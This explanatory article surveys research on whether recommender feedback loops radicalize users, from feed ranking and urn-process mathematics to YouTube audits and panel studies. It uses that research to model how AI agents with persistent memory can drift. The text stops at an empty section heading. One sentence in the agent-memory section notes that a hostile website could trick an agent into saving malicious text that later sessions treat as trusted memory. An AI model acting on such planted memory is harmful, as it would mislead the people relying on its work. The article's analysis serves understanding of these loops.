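# Recommender-System Radicalization Research as a Model for Self-Reinforcing Loops in AI Agents

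## The radicalization claim and the loop it describes

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as suggested videos, posts in a feed or films on a streaming service's front page. Most recommenders choose by predicting, from past behaviour, what the person will watch, click or share. The recommendations influence what the person does next, and that behaviour informs later predictions, which makes the process a feedback loop. Critics have argued that this loop radicalizes people, meaning that it moves their views or their viewing toward extreme positions. Researchers have tested this claim with automated accounts, browsing records and experiments, and they disagree about the size of the effects. Their methods now matter for AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by searching, reading and taking notes, because agents also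 choose new material partly on the basis of what they chose before.

### How a recommender chooses

A large platform has too many items to score each one for every visitor. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a quick first stage called candidate generation therefore narrows them to a few hundred. A ranking stage then scores each candidate, and a re-ranking stage adjusts the order so that, for example, a single author does not fill the screen. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the same sequence as the common design of commercial systems. The score usually reflects predicted engagement, a loose term for reactions the platform can log immediately, such as a share or the seconds spent on a post. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time. Until 2012 it ranked by clicks, and clickbait thumbnails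 spread across the site.

One real formula is open to view, because X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed. A model takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of 15 different actions. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that would probably annoy the user ranks lower. The weights determine what the feed favours, but X left their values out of the code it released in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) pointed out. The formula has no term for politics or extremity. A tilt toward extreme posts would have to come from people's predicted reactions or the weights on them.

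The platform then logs what the user does with the list. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves more than half a million such records. The ranking model reads the user's history as input, so the log changes the next list. The log also supplies training data for later versions of the model. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) stresses that live systems therefore learn from behaviour that their own recommendations influenced.

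*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes this problem at an image-sharing site. Engineers trained a first ranking model on users' reactions to results that no such model had ordered. Over the following months, the log recorded reactions only to images that the new model had ranked highly. When the engineers trained a successor on the latest data, with the same features, it could not beat the model already running. To fix this, they showed unranked results in random order on a small share of each user's queries and trained on the reactions to those. The loop ran through clicks, logs and models, and it would have done the same damage even if users' opinions and tastes had never changed.

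### The filter bubble and the rabbit hole

The activist Eli Pariser made the earlier of the two famous complaints about personalization. In a New York Times op-ed of May 2011, reprinted in part in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, he wrote that two people who search Google for "Egypt" may get significantly different results because they have clicked on different things in the past. He called the outcome the filter bubble, which he defined in an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), as the personal universe of information that someone lives in online. He worried that filters would omit what people seldom click on, such as news from Afghanistan, even during a war. In his TED talk that year, transcribed by Digitalcast, he added that users don't decide what gets into the bubble or see what the filters leave out.

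Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, claimed that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to content more extreme than what they started with. While she was watching Donald Trump's rallies for an article, the site began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and the recommendations led to conspiracy theories about secret government agencies and the attacks of September 11. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She argued that YouTube earns more the longer people stay, and that its algorithm had apparently learned that more extreme content keeps them watching. She compared the site to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. The diners' tastes adjust, they want more of it, and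 the managers say they are only serving what people ask for.

A moderate voter whose feed carried only moderate news from one side, year after year, could be in a complete filter bubble without their views changing. A site that led every visitor, from any starting point, to the same few extreme videos would be a rabbit hole without personalization. Finding that two users get different results for the same search therefore supports Pariser's claim but doesn't test Tufekci's, which requires following one user through time. Retraining can produce still another pattern. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* found that retraining made users' behaviour more alike, which is close to the opposite of a unique universe for each of them.

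The claims have common ground. Pariser's book describes a "you loop", which he likened to reverb from an amplifier (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023, *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*). Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, see a close similarity between the 2018 argument and the earlier warnings. But a loop can keep confirming who someone is without pushing them toward an extreme.

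Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's experiment informal and unscientific, though he noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had come to similar conclusions. Everything Tufekci observed, and everything she cites from the Journal and from the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot, concerns what YouTube recommended. No observation supports the part of the restaurant story in which tastes adjust, and Tufekci herself responded to YouTube's Holocaust denial recommendations by writing a critical op-ed.

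The commercial explanation is better supported, but only in part. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert working group, also says that companies that depend on advertising reward their product teams for short-term gains in use. This explains why platforms try to maximize watching, but it doesn't show whether people watch more when the content gets more extreme, which depends on how viewers behave.

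### Four links

Stray and colleagues want to drop the terms "bubble" and "rabbit hole" because almost every study defines them differently. They propose that researchers measure what a person engages with, what the recommender shows and what the person thinks, and then test how each affects the next. The same loop can be divided slightly more finely into four links. *Selection* is what the system shows, and *uptake* is how the person changes on seeing it. *Retention* is what remains of that change by the next round, and *return* is how what remains affects the next selection.

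For example, YouTube might show a viewer a video about vaccines that leaves them a little more suspicious of vaccines. A week later, some of that suspicion remains, the viewer has a new subscription, and the platform has a record of the view. The viewer now clicks on a title that would not have interested them before, and the recommender uses that click to offer more videos like it. Retention is listed as a separate step because a change of opinion that fades by the next morning can't affect the next week's feed.

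Uptake is the hardest of the four to observe. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyzes mathematically how recommendations could drive a person's interests to extremes, but it acknowledges that interests are hidden variables and that any practical study needs a proxy for them. The return link is complicated too, because people also find things without a recommender's help. In the simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), users sometimes choose from items they already know about, whatever the recommender suggests. A log full of extreme videos may therefore reflect a taste the viewer already had.

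Evidence for one link is not evidence for a loop, because one link can easily exist without the others. Stray and colleagues mention the curricula that extremist organizations use for recruitment. These may change a student profoundly, but nothing the student does alters the next lesson. At Pinterest, what users did altered what they were shown next, but their beliefs did not change. Even a complete loop may fade instead of growing, depending on its gain, the factor by which one pass around the loop multiplies a small deviation. The deviation dies out if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

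Stray and colleagues judge that researchers have demonstrated every part of the loop in at least some setting, usually with effects that are small or depend on context. They still don't infer a complete loop, because the measurements can't be combined. For example, one team scores a video's slant by which politicians the people who share it follow, while another measures how an advertisement changed voting preferences, so researchers can't multiply the two results to estimate a combined effect.

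A loop that closes may also do some good. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment and describes how an intervention gave a recommender fresh data on its users, which let it correct mistaken estimates of what they liked. The correction travelled from behaviour to training data to later recommendations, the same path that can carry an error.

### Radicalization, issue polarization and affective polarization

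Studies of uptake also differ in which change they look for. Radicalization is movement toward an extreme, in opinion or in what a person consumes. Issue polarization is a widening gap between people's positions on some policy, such as the minimum wage. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political party, and surveys often measure it by asking people to rate a party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

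Policy opinions, partisan animosity and radicalization can change independently. Someone may grow to loathe the other party without changing their view of the minimum wage, and a person who drifts into a violent fringe that despises both parties may answer a question about wages much as before. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments used videos on gun control and the minimum wage, therefore measured opinions on the issue separately from partisan animosity. To measure radicalization itself, Stray and colleagues suggest a questionnaire called the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale.

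Radicalization may also be rare, which makes averages a poor guide to it. Suppose a recommender moved one viewer in a thousand by 50 points on a 100-point scale and left everyone else alone. The average would shift by 0.05 points, too little for an ordinary survey experiment to detect. Liu and colleagues state that their design does not address long exposure or especially susceptible groups, and so does not rule out that YouTube radicalizes some people.

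### A language-model agent and its week

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the many numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it reads before each output. The weights ordinarily stay fixed once the model is deployed. An agent is a language model that works through many steps using tools. At each step, the model writes a command, such as a web search, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context before the next step. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists the contents of the context as instructions, outside data and the message history. That history includes the model's own earlier outputs.

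Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this in symbols. Let sₜ be everything the agent has at step t, both its context and its stored notes. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, builds from it the text that the model will read, c(sₜ). The model, with weights θ, then draws an action:

aₜ ~ π_θ( · | c(sₜ) )

The tool returns an observation oₜ, and the harness combines sₜ, aₜ and oₜ into the next state, sₜ₊₁. The weights θ stay fixed, so from one step to the next the model keeps only what the harness includes in its next input. If such an agent drifts, meaning that its behaviour changes lastingly over a deployment without anyone asking for it, the cause must pass through that text or through the tools and data around the model.

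A model's context is finite, and the model recalls its contents less accurately as it fills up, according to a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers therefore have long-running agents condense or clear old material and keep notes outside the context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes an arrangement in which each session starts with a fresh context. The agent loses whatever it built up in the last session unless it was saved in a memory store, a collection of text documents that the agent reads and edits like files. The page also warns that a hostile website could trick an agent into saving malicious text, which later sessions would read as trusted memory.

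Suppose a power company has an agent write a short briefing every weekday on the price of sodium-ion batteries. On Monday, in the selection step, the agent searches and opens ten pages, three of them from the same optimistic trade newsletter. In the uptake step, the newsletter's figures enter the context and make the briefing more optimistic than the other seven pages alone would have, though the model's weights don't change. Before the session ends, the agent saves a note that the newsletter has the most current prices, and only this note carries over to the next session. On Tuesday, a new session reads the note before searching, goes to the newsletter first, and takes five of its ten pages from there, so the return link has completed the loop.

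The newsletter might supply five pages again on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Every briefing would then lean the same way because of Monday's note, but the agent would read that one note four times, with the same effect each time, so the lean wouldn't grow. Or the count might climb to six, eight and nine as each session adds a more favorable comment about the newsletter to the file. That looks like a self-reinforcing loop, but the newsletter may just have published more that week. Someone would have to run the same agent without its notes to find out.

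In another version of the week, the agent finds a government price series on Wednesday, sees that the newsletter's figures are too low, and corrects its note. On Thursday it reads only two pages from the newsletter. Developers market memory by promising this kind of improvement. In Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten reports that agents that learned from earlier sessions made 97% fewer first-pass errors. The three versions of the battery agent's week are identical up to Tuesday evening.

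## When a feedback loop amplifies and when it settles

The battery agent's lean toward the newsletter can hold steady, grow or fade, depending on how the material it has already saved affects what it saves next. Mathematicians have studied such processes since the 1920s, usually by imagining an urn from which someone draws a ball at random, then adds more balls according to its colour. The results apply equally to a feed or a memory store.

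Let x be the share of one kind of item in the store, here the share of notes that come from the newsletter, and let g(x) be the chance that the next note comes from it too. If the store holds n notes, then nx of them are newsletter notes, and after one more note the expected share is (nx + g(x)) / (n + 1). The expected change in x is therefore

(g(x) − x) / (n + 1)

So x moves toward g(x) on average. If half of the notes come from the newsletter but the agent takes 60% of its new notes from there, the newsletter's share will tend to rise. The rise slows as the store fills, because each new note is a smaller fraction of the total.

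A fixed point is a share p that reproduces itself, so that g(p) = p. Suppose chance pushes the store a small distance d above p. The next note then comes from the newsletter with a probability of about p + m·d, where m is the slope of g at p. If m is 0.8, the newsletter's share of new notes is lower than its share of the store, so the new notes dilute the excess. If m is 1.5, its share of new notes is higher, and the excess grows. A fixed point is stable if the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. In a feed that replaces all its items every round, d becomes m·d each time, so the slope is the gain of the loop. A store that keeps everything has the same threshold, but its share changes more slowly.

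*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) collects the theorems for the case where chance decides each addition. If g is continuous, the share is certain to approach the fixed points. It can settle at a stable one but not at an unstable one, because random fluctuations keep pushing it off and the drift then carries it away. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) gives a compact version for smooth g, in which the share converges to a fixed point where the slope is at most 1, and a slope of exactly 1 is the borderline between stable and unstable.

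### Three rules for choosing the next item

Suppose first that the agent picks one of its existing notes at random and takes its next note from the same source. This is the Pólya urn. Here g(x) = x, so every share is a fixed point, the slope is 1 everywhere, and the share does not drift on average. If the store starts with one newsletter note and one note from elsewhere, the first addition makes the split two to one in favor of one source or the other. As Pemantle explains, the share settles in the long run at a random value, and from this start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

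Under this rule, early chance additions have a lasting effect. Stores whose first addition came from the newsletter end up with two thirds newsletter notes on average, and the others end up with one third. In a store that began with 100 notes of each kind, the same addition would move the expected final share only from 0.5 to about 0.5025. Economists call this lock-in. It can easily mislead an observer, because one store in five ends up with at least 90% of its notes from a single side, although the rule favours neither side and amplifies nothing on average.

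Now let the agent look at three random notes and follow the majority. The next note comes from the newsletter if all three do, which has probability x³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). Adding these gives

g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope is 1.5 at 0.5, so an even split is unstable, and zero at 0 and 1, so those points are stable. At a share of 0.4, g is 0.352 and the share tends to fall toward 0, while at 0.6, g is 0.648 and it tends to rise toward 1. Pemantle uses the same rule as an example and shows that the share is certain to end at 0 or 1. It is less certain early on which of the two it will reach. With 6 newsletter notes out of 10, the expected rise in the share from the next note is only about 0.004, so a chance run of other notes can still take the share below one half and then down to 0.

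For partial correction, let the agent copy a random note 80% of the time and otherwise toss a fair coin between the newsletter and other sources. That gives

g(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

The only fixed point is 0.5, and the slope is 0.8. When 90% of the notes in a store come from the newsletter, only 82% of new notes do, so the store drifts back toward an even split.

In a feed that replaced all its items every round, and had so many that luck hardly mattered, a starting share of 0.6 would develop like this:

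| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one item | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Majority of three | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Partial correction | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

A store that never discards anything returns much more slowly. Its average deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−m), so with a slope of 0.8 the store has to become 32 times as large before the deviation halves. Pemantle discusses an urn that, after each draw, gains 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. Many people are surprised that this urn also ends at an even split. Its slope is about 0.998, so it is stable in theory, but it would have to become about 10^150 times as large to halve a deviation, and nobody could observe that recovery.

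A stable loop can also settle far from an even split. If the coin in the last rule favoured the newsletter nine times out of ten, g(x) would be 0.18 + 0.8x, and the share would settle at 0.9. The slope determines whether deviations grow, and the rest of the rule determines where the loop settles. An experimenter can measure g for an agent's memory store by setting x and counting what the agent adds.

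### How repeated pushes add up

Opinions fade, unlike notes in a store that keeps everything. Suppose that a feed pushes a person's attitude by s points in every period, and that a share ρ of any accumulated change survives to the next period. The change is s after one period, s + ρs after two, and s + ρs + ρ²s after three. It levels off at the value L that reproduces itself, so that L = ρL + s, which gives

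L = s / (1 − ρ)

With a push s of 2 points and a retention ρ of 0.5, the total goes 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and levels off at 4. With a retention of 0.9, it goes 2, 3.8, 5.4 and approaches 20, taking 22 periods to reach 18. An experiment that lasted one period would show the same 2-point change in both cases. Estimating s and ρ for real people therefore requires experiments that also follow the participants afterwards.

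A billboard on the way to work could produce the same rise from 2 points to 20 without a feedback loop, by giving the same push in every period. To add feedback, suppose the recommender responds to the person's changed clicks, so that each accumulated point adds k points to the next push. The level becomes s / (1 − ρ − k), and the gain of the whole loop is ρ + k.

With k = 0.05, the final level rises only from 4 to about 4.4 at a retention of 0.5, but it doubles from 20 to 40 at a retention of 0.9. If k were 0.1 instead, the gain at a retention of 0.9 would be 1, and the total would climb by 2 points every period until it reached the end of the scale. The same response by the recommender can therefore have a negligible effect on people who soon forget what they saw and a decisive effect on people who don't. A study that measures only how strongly a feed reacts to clicks can't distinguish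 these cases.

### Mathematical models of recommender loops

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 paper from DeepMind, applies this kind of analysis to recommenders. It represents a user's interest in each item as a number and calls the loop degenerate if interests can drift arbitrarily far from where they began. In the simplest case, the next level of interest is a multiple of the current one plus a constant. As in the formula above, interest levels off if the multiple is between 0 and 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

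They also proved a theorem for changes that are partly random. Suppose that each change is limited in size, and that strong interests and strong dislikes both tend to get stronger, by at least some minimum amount on average. Then a person's interest in an item that keeps coming back is certain to move to one extreme or the other. This holds even if the recommender picks items at random, so in this model the recommender only affects how fast it happens.

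To compare how fast interests drift under different recommenders, the researchers simulated a user who saw five out of 100 items at a time, for 5,000 steps. Clicking an item moved the user's interest in it by a fixed amount, at most 0.01, and ignoring it moved that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that knew them perfectly, more slowly under two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random selection. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed recommender's choices sped up the drift, because it brought up items for which interest could grow faster. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items, so that no item had to be recommended again and again forever.

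The weak assumption is that strong interest tends to grow. It doesn't hold for someone who is bored by the fiftieth jogging video, and the researchers had no data on how common such people are.

Recent models often build in the outcome just as directly. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a user with an opinion x between 0 and 1 and a recommender that shows content at 1 if x is above 0.5 and content at 0 otherwise. The opinion then moves a fraction α of the way toward what the user saw:

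new x = (1 − α)x + α × content

If α is 0.1, users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations. This resembles the majority rule, except that it jumps at one half instead of having a slope of 1.5 there.

De Pasquale and colleagues then replace a share of the recommendations with random content, which keeps opinions away from the extremes but reduces engagement. With 20% random content, a user above the midpoint sees content that averages 0.9, so the user's opinion drifts toward 0.9 unless a run of random items carries it across the middle. The two camps are therefore still far apart. They call random content a crude tool and prefer rankings that add other viewpoints while still matching the user's other tastes. Planning further ahead does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026)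 analyzes recommenders that minimize a cost over time and finds that if the cost lacks a certain positivity property, even the optimal recommendations may leave the loop unstable.

In other models, the loop can either amplify or settle. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated 500 users over 1,000 rounds. Users watched content longer if they agreed with it and held strong views. Their opinions moved toward what they watched, but were always pulled back toward where they started. The recommender combined each user's history with what was popular overall.

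When only two stances existed, one at each extreme, the population polarized. With three to nine stances, polarization fell because a neutral or mild item tended to go viral and draw everyone toward it. With many more, everyone found something close to their existing view, and opinions hardly moved. Two earlier models had seemed to contradict each other. In one, a user offered only extreme articles was radicalized, while in the other, a population offered the full range of opinions stayed as it was. Davidson and Ye obtained both results from a single model by changing the number of stances.

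The result also depended on the population's initial opinions. Under strong personalization, a population that began mostly neutral became about 69% more extreme, measured by the average of squared opinions, while one that began divided became slightly less extreme. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that their model allows only one item at a time to go viral, except in the two-stance case. Separate camps therefore can't each have their own viral hit, which probably makes virality look more unifying than it is.

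*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) reversed the ranking of feeds by changing an assumption about people. The model simulates 200 people who hold opinions from −1 to 1 and see posts from others. If people only ever move toward the opinions they encounter, a feed that ignores opinion reduces division and a feed of similar views preserves it, as in the usual account of echo chambers. If opinions at a distance of 0.9 or more from a person's own repel them instead, the feed that ignores opinion drives almost everyone to the ends of the scale. The average distance from neutral is then about 1.00 for that feed, 0.95 for a feed that seeks out controversy, and 0.79 for the feed of similar views.

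Once two camps have formed, each moves away from the other in proportion to how much of the other it sees, so a feed of similar views drives them apart less. Araújo notes that the evidence for such repulsion is mixed, and that laboratory experiments have found little of it. A regulator deciding whether to require more varied feeds would get opposite answers from the two versions of this model, and further simulation could not show which version describes people.

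### Language models in place of users

Researchers can have a language model play each user instead of writing a rule for how people respond. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, with about 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and about 20,000 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender offered every shopper five items, the language model chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices.

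The range of product categories that shoppers saw narrowed in most cases, but how much it narrowed depended heavily on the recommender. For office products, the overlap between two shoppers' lists at the end averaged 0.22 under one conventional recommender and 0.06 under one that generates a code for each item piece by piece. For toys, the variety of fine-grained categories under the code-generating recommender stayed above its starting level throughout. The study covers the full loop, in which shoppers' choices change the training data and then the next offers. But it measured what shoppers saw, and a narrowing of shopping choices is very different from radicalization.

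*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) simulated networks of 100 users whose opinions on remote work ranged from −1 to 1. At each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post, and a language model updated each recipient's opinion. In the baseline, posts went only to a user's existing contacts. The study compared this with two kinds of recommendation, one that added permanent connections before the simulation began and one that sent every post to four extra users. It chose the new connections and extra recipients either by shared contacts alone or by closeness in the network combined with similarity of opinion.

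Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, averaged 0.64 out of a maximum of 1 in the baseline. It was higher in all four conditions with recommendations, by an average of 0.05 to 0.12 over ten runs. The 95% confidence interval was 0.013 to 0.095 for the smallest difference and 0.044 to 0.206 for the largest.

But recommendations also led users to read more posts. Runs with recommendations took 113 steps on average to deliver as many posts as the baseline did in 200. When the researchers stopped the runs at that number of posts, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.15. Part of the original difference therefore came from users moving faster along a path they were already on, which in the urn model corresponds to adding more balls without changing g.

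Most of these conditions also lacked the return link, because new connections were fixed from the start and shared contacts don't depend on opinions. Only the condition that sent posts to extra users partly by similarity of opinion updated its recommendations as opinions changed. That condition had the largest difference from the baseline, both before and after matching, which is what an amplifying loop would produce. But the researchers tested each condition only against the baseline, and the intervals overlap too much to attribute the extra polarization to the loop.

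After reading a more moderate post from their own side, the simulated users became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases, depending on the language model. They also kept each stance unchanged until the next post arrived (a retention of 1). If real opinions fade between posts, they would accumulate less. The simulation also assumed that people accept every recommended connection and read every recommended post.

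Direct comparisons with people give more reason for doubt. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments, and had six language models simulate each person. When a model received the person's real starting opinion, its predictions were mostly free of systematic bias. But the simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, in smaller steps, and were generally neutral too often. Without the real starting opinions, the simulations failed altogether.

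This is a serious problem for simulations with many rounds, because only the first round can start from real opinions. Every later round starts from the model's earlier answers, and Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" as the errors build up. A researcher could then mistake a feedback loop inside the simulation for one between people and their feeds.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models imitate the participants in an earlier experiment, in which 341 people rated political statements, saw other participants' ratings and could revise their own. They correlated each revision with the gap between the participant's own rating and the ratings they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and averaged 0.47 for the six models that answer without reasoning first. Eleven of the twelve models conformed more than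 the people they imitated.

These errors skew results in different directions, so a researcher can't simply subtract them. Excessive conformity exaggerates how far people move toward what they see, a bias toward neutral answers hides extreme views, and the users in the remote work simulation sometimes became more extreme for no obvious reason. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), another simulation with language models as participants, therefore presents its findings as hypotheses to test on people.

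Even a small error in the gain matters if a loop is close to the threshold. Suppose the true gain is 0.95, but simulated users respond about a tenth too strongly, so the simulated gain is 1.05. After 20 passes round the loop, a deviation of 1 point shrinks to 0.36 points among real people but grows to 2.65 in the simulation.

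## What recommenders show people over time

Simulations can't settle how strong these loops are in practice, but researchers have also measured real platforms, mostly YouTube. Many of these studies are audits, which use real or automated accounts to record what a recommender suggests. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers 23 studies from 2013 to 2021, whose designs and outcome measures varied too much for a meta-analysis. The main difficulty is that a viewing history reflects both supply (what creators upload and the recommender offers) and demand (what people want to watch and might look for anyway). Someone may watch an extremist video because YouTube suggested it, because a friend sent a link, or because they already subscribe to the channel.

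### Comment trails and recommendation networks

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) tracked people through their comments. The researchers sorted 281 political channels into three communities. Hosts in the "Intellectual Dark Web" discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers added 68 media channels for comparison and collected 72 million comments.

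Of the people who had commented only on the two milder communities in 2017 and could still be tracked the next year, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, compared with at most about 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder communities.

The comments show real people moving toward Alt-right channels over several years, but not why they moved. Everyone in the tracked groups started with no Alt-right comments, so their count could only rise. The Alt-right channels had also published only about a fifth of their videos before 2016, so some people may have moved because there was much more to watch.

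Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019, without logging in. They built a network of which channels led to which, and simulated visitors who followed five recommendations at random. Visitors who started at an Alt-lite channel came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when they followed the recommended channels listed on channel pages, and about once in 2,000 attempts when they followed recommended videos. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation kept visitors inside the labelled channels, while more than three quarters of the real video recommendations led elsewhere.

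In *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026) mapped 154,311 recommendation links between videos on 40 topics. They found that networks of conspiracy videos were small and sparse. A video's view count predicted how often YouTube recommended it, but its emotional tone did not.

Such networks show what a visitor without a history can reach. They leave out personalization, the part of the system that could form a loop with a particular user. People also don't click at random. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't support bold claims about the recommender's role.

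### Real accounts and automated accounts

In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) studied recommendations made to real, personalized accounts. In the fall of 2020, 1,639 American users installed a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations, and each started from one of 24 assigned videos. Some then clicked on whatever interested them most, while others followed a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Among users who chose freely, Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than others. This difference disappeared among those who followed a rule, so it came mainly from users' choices.

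In both groups, the current video strongly predicted the next recommendations, and the two most recent videos mattered most. As people kept watching, the recommendations covered a narrower range of views and moved toward moderately conservative content for Democrats and Republicans alike. This convergence from both sides looks more like a stable fixed point somewhat right of center than a loop with a gain above 1, which would have driven the two parties' feeds apart.

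However, the task lasted one session, and the participants were a convenience sample. The people who followed a rule also used their own accounts, so any effect of years of recommendations on those accounts remained in both groups.

Automated accounts avoid this problem because researchers control their entire watch history. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then opened YouTube's homepage before following the "up next" recommendations from a starting video for about 20 steps.

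The homepage matched the bots' politics closely. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right bots, and a very-left one for 58% of the very-left bots. But there was little escalation in slant after that. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right bots saw rose from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail. That average includes only videos already in the very-right category, so it doesn't measure how common they were. A separate count found that they became 37% more common over the trail. The very-left bots saw no comparable increase.

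Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels on published lists of problematic content, which include QAnon and white identity channels but also Intellectual Dark Web and socialist channels. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the bots encountered at least one such channel. Low rates add up over many steps. With a 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about one bot in three would encounter at least one.

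These bots accepted every recommendation and had watched only videos from a single political category. Few people behave this way, so the bots show what the recommender would do to a completely passive partisan. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click. They describe radicalization on YouTube as an interaction between supply and demand in which the algorithm also plays a role. Extremist publishers can reach an audience that is already radicalized, and advertising money encourages them to produce more.

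### What people actually watched

Panel studies record the behavior of real people over months or years. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. People who mainly watched far-right channels made up about 0.05% of the panel, and their number fell slightly after late 2016. But far-right videos' share of total watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, so a small audience was watching more. The share for "anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposition to progressive politics, grew faster, from 0.31% to 1.02%.

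The researchers also split the records into sessions of nearly continuous viewing. On average, people did not move toward more extreme videos as a session went on. Viewers of far-right videos also visited a meaningful amount of far-right content elsewhere on the web. According to a summary by the Computational Social Science Lab, a recommender that radicalized people should have produced more radical viewing on YouTube than off it, but the researchers found a strong correlation between radical viewing on YouTube and off it.

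That test is weaker than it sounds, because the same correlation would appear if YouTube introduced people to far-right ideas and they then started reading far-right websites. The panel also recorded only page visits, so it can't show which recommendations people saw and ignored.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 American participants watched between July and December 2020, along with the recommendations shown beside them. They then defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and counted the cases left after adding each one. The study's "alternative" channels correspond roughly to the anti-woke category in the earlier panel.

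| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the previous video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

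About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, such as from links on social media. Hostile sexism, measured in a 2018 survey, predicted how much time people spent on both kinds of channel. These findings suggest strong demand for such videos. But the last two conditions exclude existing subscribers, who may have subscribed because of a recommendation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* likewise notes that this study doesn't rule out a role for recommendations in first exposing viewers to such content.

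### Counterfactual bots

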